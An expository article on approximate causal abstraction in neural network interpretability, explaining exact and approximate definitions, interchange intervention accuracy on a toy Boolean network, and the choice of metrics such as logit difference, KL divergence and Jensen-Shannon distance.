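# Approximate causal abstraction: measuring how far a simple algorithm explains a neural network

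## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm, exactly or in part

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, often called neurons. A unit's activation is the number it holds on a given input. Engineers choose the layout of the units, and training then adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps, and they often report that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such a claim means and how to test it. It grew out of attempts to describe ordinary physical systems, such as the weather, at more than one level of detail.

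Correct outputs don't show which algorithm a network uses. For example, a system can compute the Boolean function y = (a AND b) OR c, where each input is 0 or 1, by finding a AND b and then combining the result with c using OR. It can also find a OR c and b OR c, then join the two with AND, which gives the same answer on all eight input combinations. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a task with this logical form. They used only input-output pairs, and they point out that a model trained this way could learn either computation.

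Finding an algorithm's intermediate value inside a network doesn't show that the network implements the algorithm either. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small network that adds three numbers i, j and k using three hidden units. The output depends only on the unit that holds the whole sum i + j + k. The other two units hold i + j and k, so someone reading the activations would naturally conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, but changing those two units would not change the output. To tell whether a network uses a value, one has to change the value and watch the output.

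### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The first way of computing y, written as a causal model H, has three rules:

- P = a AND b
- C = c
- Y = P OR C

The inputs a, b and c come from outside the model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, call a setting of everything outside the model a context. For a network, the context is just the input. If the rules contain no loops, a context determines every other value, and we can compute these values by applying the rules in order.

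An intervention replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. In the simplest case, the replacement is a constant. With the input (0, 0, 0), H normally gives P = 0, C = 0 and Y = 0. The intervention P←1 sets P to 1 even though a AND b is 0, and the unchanged rule for Y then gives Y = 1. A causal model therefore specifies both the output for each input and the values its variables would take if any of them were set differently.

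Some interventions don't make sense. Beckers and colleagues cite the example of changing the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. They therefore give each causal model a list of allowed interventions.

A network is a causal model too. Its variables are the activations, and the rule for each one is the arithmetic that computes it from the layer below. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets networks up this way, with one node of the causal graph for each neuron in a layer. A network is much easier to study than the weather or a brain, because experimenters know every rule and can set any variable to any value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *Causal Abstraction*, noting that in one sense we already have every low-level causal fact about a network. We still lack a description that a person can understand and use.

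Here is a network L small enough to check by hand. It has three internal units and an output O:

- N1 = a
- N2 = b
- N3 = c
- O = (N1 AND N2) OR N3

A real network would do this with weighted sums, but that doesn't affect anything below. L gives the right answer on all eight inputs. Suppose someone proposes that H explains L, with N1 playing the role of P, N3 playing the role of C, and N2 having no counterpart. This claim is wrong, but no test of ordinary inputs and outputs can show that.

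### Two routes that must meet

Suppose that an experimenter intervenes on the network and wants to describe the result in the vocabulary of the algorithm. One route is to run the network under the intervention and translate the state it ends up in. The other is to translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. H is an exact abstraction of L if both routes always lead to the same place. With the three maps that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use, the condition is

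τ( L(u, i) ) = H( δ(u), ω(i) )

for every context u and every allowed intervention i on the network. The parts are:

- L(u, i) is the full state of the network, meaning the value of every variable, when it runs on input u under intervention i.
- τ translates a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm.
- δ translates network inputs into algorithm inputs. A language model reads a string of tokens, for instance, where the algorithm takes three truth values.
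- ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.
- H(·, ·) is the state of the algorithm for the translated input and intervention.

In the version of Beckers and colleagues, τ must be surjective, so every state of the algorithm is the translation of some state of the network. The modeller can't choose ω freely, because τ determines it. To translate an intervention on the network, the modeller applies τ to every network state compatible with it. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some intervention on the algorithm, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise ω is undefined for that network intervention, and the experimenter has no intervention on the algorithm to compare it with.

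For the toy network, δ leaves the three inputs unchanged, τ takes P from N1, C from N3 and Y from O, and ω translates N1←1 into P←1. With the input (0, 0, 0) and the intervention N1←1, the first route gives N1 = 1, N2 = 0, N3 = 0 and O = 0 in the network, which τ translates into P = 1, C = 0, Y = 0. The second route runs the algorithm on (0, 0, 0) with P forced to 1, and gives P = 1, C = 0, Y = 1. The two routes disagree about Y, and one such disagreement is enough to refute the claim that the network implements the algorithm exactly.

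The equation fails even without an intervention. On the input (1, 0, 0), N1 is 1, which translates to P = 1, while the algorithm computes P = 1 AND 0 = 0. But Y is 0 on both routes, so comparing only outputs would miss the failure. Experimenters can compare full states or only outputs, and those who study trained networks mostly compare outputs.

### Groups of variables, and what gets left out

The equation by itself puts few limits on τ. It could compute one high-level variable from variables throughout the network, so that no particular part could be said to do that variable's job. Constructive abstraction rules this out by requiring that each high-level variable have its own group of network variables, that no two groups overlap, and that a separate map for each group translate its values. Any network variables left over go into a remainder that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.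 In their version, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues consider only interventions that set whole groups and never target the remainder.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a case where this succeeds. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether each pair matches and an output that compares the two variables. Their hand-wired network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit. In the first hidden layer, one unit holds x1 − x2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x1 and x2 are the inputs for the first pair. A second unit does the same for x2 − x1. The two units hold equal values exactly when x1 = x2, so they form the group for "the first pair matches", and the group's map checks whether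 their values are equal. The other two units do the same for the second pair.

The remainder includes the whole second hidden layer, even though every signal passes through it on the way to the output. This is legitimate because the first hidden layer's values fully determine the second's, so the second layer adds nothing of its own. Leaving a variable unmapped therefore means claiming that, with the mapped variables held at given values, it makes no further difference to the output.

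N2 in the toy network fails that condition. Hold N1 at 1 and N3 at 0, and the output is whatever N2 is.

A better alignment groups N1 and N2 together for P, uses AND as the map for that group, and keeps N3 with C, leaving nothing unassigned. The two routes then give the same result for every input and every intervention on whole groups. So H correctly describes L, and the original claim was wrong only about where P is. A bad result in a test like this counts against the combination of algorithm and alignment, and it takes more work to find out which one is wrong.

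In a trained network, grouping neurons may not be enough to find the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a case in which researchers trained a network on the two-pairs task instead of wiring it by hand. The researchers could not find the algorithm by assigning sets of neurons to its variables. They did find it after rotating the coordinate system of a hidden layer, so that each high-level variable lined up with a set of directions in that layer rather than particular units. But the more kinds of recoding a researcher allows, the more algorithms a given network will count as implementing. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence and define implementation relative to a chosen class of recodings. Much current work on language models allows only linear ones.

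### Interchange interventions

An experimenter can set an activation to any number, but it is hard to say what a number the network never produces by itself should mean in the algorithm. The usual solution is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations of the group under study, then runs the network on the base with that group set to the recorded values. The experimenter does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

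Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain this with an algorithm that adds three numbers by first computing S = x + y and then adding z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing S with 9 in the base run changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 3 = 12. If some location in a network holds x + y, then copying its activations from the source run into the base run should also change the network's output from 6 to 12. If the network's output after this swap matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, the location has the causal role of S.

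With this method, the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance how the network encodes 9, because the source input supplies the value at both levels. On small tasks, the experimenter can also test every combination of inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do this for a larger handmade network on the two-pairs task, with three possible shapes in each of the four positions. That makes 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with a single source, and 531,441 combinations in which the two intermediate variables take their values from two different sources. The algorithm and the network agree on all of them.

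In the toy example, swapping P means copying N1 from the network's source run into its base run, and P from the algorithm's source run into its base run. Inputs are in the order (a, b, c).

| Base | Source | P after the swap | Output of H | N1 after the swap | N2, N3 (from the base) | Output of L | Agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | yes |
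| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |

In the top row, the swap changes the output from 0 to 1 at both levels, but this apparent evidence for the claim depends on b happening to be 1 in both inputs. The middle row uses the same source with a base where b = 0. The algorithm takes the value of "a AND b" from the source and doesn't use b again, while the network takes only a from the source and combines it with the base's b. The mismatch is reversed in the bottom row, where "a AND b" is 0 in the source but N1 is 1, and the base supplies b = 1.

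A swap of P fails exactly when c is 0 in the base, a is 1 in the source, and b differs between the base and the source. If c is 1 in the base, both outputs are 1 regardless of P, so those swaps agree without testing P. Swaps of C always agree because N3 does have the role of C.

We can reach the same verdict faster by comparing the sources (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both leave N1 at 1, but P is 1 for one and 0 for the other, so no map could translate N1 = 1 into a value of P that is right for both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when two inputs share a neuron's value but differ in the matching variable's value, the abstraction doesn't hold under that alignment.

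### Why exact agreement is rare

The toy claim fails on some swaps because it is wrong, but claims about trained networks also fail on some swaps even when they seem largely true. The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It often falls between chance and perfect. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still have an IIA below 100%. This is to be expected if training rewards only correct outputs, because such training doesn't require the network's intermediate values to be as neatly organized as the algorithm's.

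The fit may be imperfect partly because of noise and partly because a network may use several mechanisms for one job. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier researchers had concluded that a model works out the position of the clause the question is about, here the second, and retrieves the name from that position. This account works well for two or three clauses, but in lists of 20 it works only near the beginning and the end. For clauses in the middle, in one of the Gemma models, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour under swaps. Many of the remaining answers came from near the predicted position, as would be expected if the position signal were blurred.

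The same swaps revealed two other mechanisms alongside the positional one. In one, the model looks up the answer through the word it goes with (the name bound to "pie"), and in the other it follows a pointer directly to the answer. The pattern recurred across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An algorithm that uses only position is therefore incomplete, though not simply false. Even the algorithm that combines all three mechanisms reaches only 95% agreement with the models' next-word predictions.

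At any point in an algorithm, a variable either has been computed or has not, but a network may carry out a step gradually over several layers, as Pîslar and colleagues found when GPT-2 small added three numbers. A claim about any one of those layers will then be right for some inputs and wrong for others.

These ideas also apply outside neural networks. Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are in general only approximate. Their main example is El Niño, the recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid, and wind is a cause of temperature. In 2016 Chalupka and colleagues compressed this into a model with one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one of the temperature states matched what climate scientists call El Niño. The smaller model made informative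 predictions, but they did not always exactly match the state obtained by translating the detailed outcome into the smaller model's variables. The ideal gas law is an older example. Real gases depart from it, but Beckers and colleagues call it extraordinarily useful for understanding and manipulating them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that matches the two-pairs algorithm except on one pair of different inputs, which the network treats as the same. Writing this exception into the rule gives a second algorithm that matches the network perfectly, and by the strict definition the network implements that one. They still see reasons to prefer the original: it is simpler, it may well be a better guide to prediction, and the odd response can be called a mistake only by comparison with it. I find it hard to see how an explanation could stay short without leaving out such exceptions.

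But under the exact definition, the relation either holds or it doesn't, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe. The original algorithm is wrong about only one pair of inputs, but it still fails, just as the claim about N1 does.

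## Stating a graded claim so that it can be measured

Suppose someone says that the toy network L roughly implements the algorithm H, with N1 in the role of P. No test could show this to be true or false yet. The two models agree on some swaps and disagree on others, and "roughly" doesn't tell us which swaps count, how bad a disagreement is, or how many are too many. To make the claim measurable, its author has to fix five things:

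- the alignment, meaning which parts of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm and how their values translate
- the contexts, meaning the inputs on which both models run
- the interventions, and the weight each one gets
- the distance, a number for how far apart the two models are on a single test
- the aggregation, the rule that turns many such numbers into one score

An author who wants a yes or no also needs a threshold.

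It is easy to treat the alignment as a technical detail, but it can decide the result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. Their network computes p AND q, where p and q are 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold, to two decimals,

H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The pair (H1, H2) is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs.

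Suppose H1 stands for p and H2 for q, and we swap p from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm then computes 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, the swap combines H1 = 0.60 from the source with H2 = 0.94 from the base. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The network and the algorithm agree on the other 15 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for swapping p is 15/16. If we undo the rotation and swap along the new axes instead, they agree on all 16. This changes the alignment but leaves the network and the algorithm the same.

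The gap was much larger in a network that the same researchers trained on the two-pairs task. They used gradient descent, which improves a solution in many small steps, to learn a rotation of a hidden layer. With the best settings, IIA reached 100% in the first hidden layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons in that layer got no higher than 60%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. In the third layer, even the learned rotations stayed close to 50%. (The scores for learned rotations are the best of three runs, on the data used to fit the rotation.)

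### A bound on the worst case

Beckers and colleagues gave the first general definition of approximate abstraction. They start with the easier case of two causal models with the same variables that differ only in their rules. People use causal models to predict the effects of interventions, so the natural comparison is to run both models under every allowed intervention in every context and record the largest distance between the resulting states. If this distance is at most α, the models' predictions never differ by more than α.

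A network and an algorithm have different variables, so we have to translate before comparing. In the notation of the previous section, the distance between them is

d_τ(L, H) = min over δ of [ max over u and i of d( τ( L(u, i) ), H( δ(u), ω(i) ) ) ]

H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if d_τ(L, H) ≤ α. The function d is a metric on the algorithm's states, applied here to the end points of the two routes. The distance between two states is zero only if they are identical, is the same in either direction, and is never greater than the total distance through a third state. The maximum ranges over every context u and every allowed intervention i. The minimum ranges over every way δ of matching the network's contexts to the algorithm's that uses all of the algorithm's contexts.

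Because α is the maximum error, an α of 0.1 guarantees that the algorithm predicts the result of any allowed intervention on any input to within 0.1. However, a single bad test can determine the score, no matter how rare it is.

Beckers and colleagues explain the minimum by saying that the matching of contexts doesn't play a major role, so they use the best one. This is reasonable in their climate example, where the context consists of unmeasured influences on wind and sea temperature and nobody has an independent way to match them. The minimum is taken last, so one matching has to serve for all the tests. If it were taken first, each test could use its own best matching, and the score would no longer describe a single translation.

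Minimizing over δ can make α too low for a neural network. For example, suppose a network has one unit that copies its input bit a to the output, and an algorithm has the rules P = NOT a and Y = P. We pair the unit with P and the network's output with Y. If δ matches input 0 with input 1 and input 1 with input 0, the two models agree on every test and α is 0, even though they give opposite answers to the same input. Researchers usually know what a network's inputs mean, so they can fix δ in advance, which leaves nothing to minimize over.

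When α = 0, the definition reduces to exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues assume that there are finitely many variables and values, so some matching achieves the minimum. If d_τ is 0, the largest distance under that matching is 0, and since distances are never negative, they are all 0. A metric is 0 only between identical states, so the two routes lead to the same state for every context and every intervention, as the exact definition requires. Conversely, an exact abstraction comes with a matching under which every distance is 0. This proof needs a true metric. If the distance compares only outputs, α = 0 shows only that the outputs always match.

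For the toy claim, let d be 0 if two states are identical and 1 otherwise. The earlier test that forced N1 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 0) is enough to give α = 1, the highest value possible with this distance. The algorithm with P forced to 1 outputs 1 in every context, so no choice of δ makes its state match the network's. An algorithm that disagreed with the network on every test would also get α = 1. With this distance, α = 1 means that the claim fails on at least one test, but it doesn't distinguish a nearly right claim from one that is wrong on every test.

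### A definition with the choices left open

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues fix much less in their definition, which they call approximate transformation. Besides the translations τ and ω, the user supplies three things:

- Sim, a function that takes two states of the algorithm and returns a number
- D, a probability distribution over the network interventions that ω can translate
- S, a statistic that summarizes the resulting numbers, such as their mean

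The score is

S, over i drawn from D, of Sim( τ( L(i) ), H( ω(i) ) )

This formula has no separate u or δ because running a network on an input counts as an intervention that sets its input variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest a D that gives weight only to interventions that set all the inputs. Otherwise the model's default input values would affect the score.

Their worked example compares ordinary addition with an algorithm that can add only multiples of 10. Suppose the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. (Their printed formula takes remainders instead, which gives the same result.) For 14 + 13 = 27, rounding the sum gives 20, and so does adding the rounded numbers. For 17 + 18 = 35, rounding the sum gives 30, but adding the rounded numbers gives 20. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the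 100 possible pairs of last digits. If D makes all these pairs equally likely, Sim is the absolute difference between the two results, and S is the mean, then the score is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

Other choices give different numbers for the same pair of models. Taking the maximum instead of the mean gives 10, and counting only whether the two sums are equal gives 55%. All three numbers are correct, but none of them means much until we know how the author computed it.

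Even the direction of the scale can cause confusion. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe Sim as a distance, but they call the algorithm an η-approximate abstraction when the score is above a cutoff η. This rule works if Sim measures similarity, with higher scores meaning a better match. In the addition example, a perfect score is 0, so the score must be below the cutoff instead.

The two definitions divide the work between formula and user as follows.

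| | τ-α approximate abstraction | Approximate transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating states (τ) | user chooses | user chooses; some states may have no translation |
| Translating interventions (ω) | follows from τ | user chooses, within limits |
| Matching inputs (δ) | formula picks the best matching | part of the user's choice of ω |
| Interventions | user lists the allowed ones; all count | user gives each one a probability |
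| Comparing two states | user chooses a metric | user chooses any numerical function |
| Aggregation | maximum | user chooses |
| Threshold | error of at most α | score above η |

With δ fixed, the first definition is a special case of the second. To get it, the user makes Sim the metric, gives every allowed intervention on every input a nonzero probability, and uses the maximum as S. The second definition does not minimize over matchings, so a user who wants that minimum has to compute the score for each matching and keep the lowest.

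Both definitions deliberately leave the choice of distance open. Beckers and colleagues point out that two researchers with the same data may care about different variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend this reasoning to the weights and the statistic. They suggest, for example, that safety might require a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input, while errors elsewhere matter less. They also want a common form in which researchers can compare interpretability methods.

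This form is flexible enough to also include scores that don't depend on a network's internal workings. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show this with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complicated one's outputs near a single input. Their definition yields LIME's score if we give equal probability to each nearby input, intervene on nothing inside the network, and average the distance between the two models' outputs. The result is technically an approximate transformation, but two networks with the same behaviour and different internal structure would get the same score. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim of "approximate abstraction" unless it comes with the list of interventions.

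### Interchange intervention accuracy as a special case

To get IIA from the general definition, let D be a distribution over interchange interventions, let Sim be 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't, and let S be the mean. The mean of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so the score is the IIA. If a swap uses one source and all n inputs are equally likely, then

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ over b and s of 1[ out_L(b, s) = out_H(b, s) ]

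Here b is the base and s is the source. The term out_L(b, s) is the network's output on b, translated into the algorithm's terms, after the chosen activations take their values from s. The term out_H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and 1[...] is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With k sources, the sum covers every combination of a base and k sources, and the divisor becomes n^(k+1).

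If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that IIA restricted to such swaps is ordinary input-output accuracy. The full average includes these n trivial tests.

The formula pairs the two interventions by their source input, which matters when a claim is wrong. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take their translation of activations from ordinary runs, and as we saw, no such translation exists for N1 = 1. Their general formula therefore doesn't strictly apply to the toy claim, but the sum over pairs of inputs still works because it compares N1←1 with P←1 if the source was (1, 1, 0), and with P←0 if the source was (1, 0, 0).

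We can now compute the IIA for swaps of P. There are 8 bases and 8 sources, so 64 pairs. Recall that a swap fails exactly when c is 0 in the base, a is 1 in the source, and b differs between the two. When all inputs are equally likely, each of these conditions holds half the time, independently of the others. The share of failures is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 8 of the 64 pairs, and

IIA = 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 = 87.5%

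If we had instead translated N1 = 1 as P = 1 throughout, as in the worst-case calculation above, the share of agreement would again be 7/8. This is a coincidence, because the two methods fail on different pairs. With the source (1, 0, 0), for example, the base (0, 1, 0) fails under the first method and passes under the second, while the base (0, 0, 0) does the reverse.

### From "α-on-average" to the general form

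IIA was in use before the general definition existed. The first attempt to ground IIA in a theory of approximate abstraction was *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), an early draft of the journal article that defines approximate transformation. The draft replaced the maximum used by Beckers and colleagues with an average. An algorithm is an α-on-average abstraction of a network if the distance between the two routes, averaged over all translatable interventions with equal weight, is at most α. As before, α = 0 gives exact abstraction.

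The draft also says that the worst case may be the better measure in some situations, and that the most general definition would allow any distribution over interventions. In principle, that definition covers both the average and the worst case, since an average equals the maximum if all the weight is on the worst test, but the user would have to find that test first. The later version solves this problem by letting the user choose the statistic as well as the distribution. It also replaces the metric with the looser Sim, which can compare outputs alone.

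In the older papers, α can stand for accuracy rather than error. A theorem in the draft states that if IIA equals α, the algorithm is an α-on-average abstraction, where the distance is 0 for equal states and 1 for unequal ones. The average of that distance is the share of failures, so an IIA of 7/8 corresponds to an error of 1/8. Taken literally, the theorem would turn a perfect IIA of 1 into α = 1, a bound that every algorithm meets. Geiger, Wu and colleagues likewise use α for the IIA itself. Another problem with the theorem is that its distance compares whole states, whereas IIA compares outputs. The journal version avoids both problems by scoring agreement between outputs as 1.

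### The toy claim, filled in

The 87.5% depends on every choice listed at the start of this section. The table below changes one choice at a time and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change | Tests that agree | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56 of 64 | 87.5% |
| Alignment: N1 and N2 together stand for P, translated by AND | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| Contexts: only bases with c = 0 | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Interventions: swap C instead of P | 64 of 64 | 100% |
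| Distance: compare P, C and Y, not just Y | 44 of 64 | 68.75% |
| Aggregation: report the worst test, not the mean | 56 of 64 | 0% |

The 68.75% figure is lower because N1 and P can differ without affecting the output, for example when the source is (1, 0, 0) and the base has c = 1.

Someone who read only that "H explains L with 87.5% accuracy" couldn't tell which row of the table it came from, or whether 87.5% was simply the share of inputs that L gets right. (L gets all of them right.) A version that another person could check would read:

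We map N1 to P, N3 to C and O to Y, with values unchanged, and leave N2 unmapped. Both models receive the same inputs (a, b, c). For each test, we draw a base and a source independently, with all eight inputs equally likely. We then copy N1 from the network's source run into its base run, and P from the algorithm's source run into its base run. The test scores 1 if O = Y and 0 otherwise. The mean score over all 64 pairs is 56/64, or 87.5%.

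## Measuring disagreement on a single intervention

In the toy example, a test produces two outputs that are each 0 or 1, so they are easy to compare. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, while the algorithm usually gives a single answer, and researchers have many ways to compare the two. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) say there is no consensus on how to measure whether a high-level explanation is valid, and they compare more than thirty candidate metrics.

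### Five scores for one answer

Suppose a trained version of L outputs probabilities for y = 0 and y = 1. After a swap of P, the algorithm's answer is 1. Let p be the probability that the network gives to that answer. Common scores include:

- Exact match: 1 if the network's most probable answer is the algorithm's answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Probability difference: the gap between two probabilities, here 1 − p.
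- Logit difference: the gap between the logits of two answers. A logit is the raw score a network gives an answer before turning its scores into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(q‖r) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / r(y) ), where q is the algorithm's distribution over answers and r is the network's. If the algorithm is certain of one answer, this is just −ln p. The unit is the nat.
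- Jensen-Shannon distance: the square root of ½KL(q‖m) + ½KL(r‖m), where m is the average of q and r. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1.

| p | Exact match | 1 − p | Logit difference | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
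| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.999999 | 1 | 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 0.0007 |

Exact match gives the same score whether the network assigns the algorithm's output a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, although the KL divergence is 0.67 nats in the first case and 0.01 in the second. It also gives opposite scores to probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, which are nearly equal.

This matters because swaps often have partial effects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which calls the same operation activation patching, notes that the output after a swap typically lies somewhere between the outputs of the two original runs. Some networks also have backup components that take over when an experimenter disrupts the usual one. In one study the paper cites, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits. The network's answer may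 then stay the same, so exact match would show no effect, but the logits would still show the 30% that the backup did not replace.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) argues for logit differences on similar grounds. Its task is to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is Mary. The main score is the average percentage by which a swap reduces the gap between the logits of the two names. For example, a swap that cuts the gap from 3 to 0.6 scores 80%, but it fails under exact match because Mary still has the higher logit.

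One advantage of exact match is that it tests only what the algorithm predicts. H predicts that y = 1, but not how confident the network should be. If the network gives its answers a probability of only 0.51 on ordinary inputs, then a probability of 0.51 after a swap may be consistent with a correct explanation. KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on y = 1 would count that ordinary uncertainty as an error in the explanation. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing the result with the network's own output on an ordinary input with the same answer.

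Probabilities have a different weakness, in that they hardly move near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires the answer's logit to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. That implies a large change inside the network, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01 nats. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, partly because it doesn't change when a component raises both answers' logits equally, and partly because a probability score may fail to reveal components that suppress the right answer.

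The choice of measure can change what researchers conclude about a network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) swapped activations in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, and used a ratio to measure how concentrated the effect was at the last token of the subject. The ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. With another way of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

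But a logit difference covers only two answers. If a swap should change the answer from Rome to Paris and the network says London, the difference between Paris and Rome may still look right. KL divergence would register the error because it uses the whole distribution. However, one confident mistake can outweigh many good results. In the table, the score for p = 0.01 is about 460 times the score for p = 0.99. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Reversing them here makes it infinite for any p below 1, because the algorithm gives the other answer a probability of 0. Jensen-Shannon distance avoids both problems because it is bounded and symmetric.

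None of these scores measures how far apart the answers themselves are. If the right answer to a sum is 27, 26 and 500 are equally wrong under exact match, and a network that is certain of either one gets the maximum Jensen-Shannon distance. A numerical distance such as |27 − 26| distinguishes them, but it makes sense only if differences between the values mean something. If we number fifty names from 1 to 50, name 3 isn't closer to name 4 than to name 40 in any useful way.

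### The distance between two routes

In 2020, Eigil Rischel proposed an abstraction error for models whose outcomes are random. The two routes are the same as before, but each now ends in a probability distribution, and the error is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, illustrate this with two laboratories that study smoking. In Lab A's model, smoking affects tar deposits, and tar affects lung cancer. Lab B's model has only smoking and a health index. Every variable is either 0 or 1, and the translation matches cancer with the index and leaves the values unchanged.

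We can write each causal step as a matrix. The columns stand for the values 0 and 1 of the cause, the rows stand for the values 0 and 1 of the effect, and each column adds up to 1. Multiplying Lab A's two matrices gives the effect of smoking on cancer:

```
tar → cancer     smoking → tar     smoking → cancer
[0.9  0.6]   ×   [1.0  0.2]    =   [0.90  0.66]
[0.1  0.4]       [0.0  0.8]        [0.10  0.34]
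```

For example, 80% of smokers have tar deposits and 20% don't, so their cancer rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Lab B's model goes there in one step:

```
smoking → health index
[0.4  0.2]
[0.6  0.8]
```

If we force someone not to smoke, the first route gives a 10% chance of cancer and the second gives 60%. The Jensen-Shannon distance between these distributions is 0.385. If we force them to smoke, the chances are 34% and 80%, and the distance is 0.336. The error is the larger distance, 0.385.

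That figure uses natural logarithms, for which the largest possible distance is about 0.833. With base 2, as in the table above, the same error is 0.463 and the largest possible distance is 1. Comparing two published errors therefore requires knowing which base each one used.

An earlier paper, *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022), has an example with a closer match. The detailed model gives cancer rates of 12% for non-smokers and 62% for smokers, and the simple one gives 20% and 70%. Both predictions are 8 percentage points too high, but the distance is 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers. The error is the larger of these, 0.077. The distances differ because a given change in probability counts for more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Someone who cares about the number of extra predicted cases would want both overestimates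 to count equally.

### Who decides which differences matter

Beckers and colleagues leave such decisions to the user. One distance they describe is

√( w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)² )

where x and x′ are two states of the high-level model and each weight w says how much a variable matters. In their example, one researcher doesn't care about predictions of gender and gives that variable a weight of 0, while another cares about gender but not height. (Strictly speaking, a weight of 0 means that the distance is no longer a true metric, so an error of 0 doesn't guarantee an exact abstraction.)

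Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, see two problems with this. One is that a researcher looking for a good high-level model has to say how important its newly invented variables are before knowing whether they are useful. In the toy example, the person proposing H would have to decide how much an error in P matters compared with an error in Y before testing whether the network has anything like P.

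The other problem is that choosing weights requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for. They argue that anyone with this knowledge can judge the model directly by the actions it recommends, and doesn't need it to resemble a more detailed model. A general measure of resemblance is therefore needed only by people who lack this knowledge. They propose Jensen-Shannon distance, which requires no weights or units.

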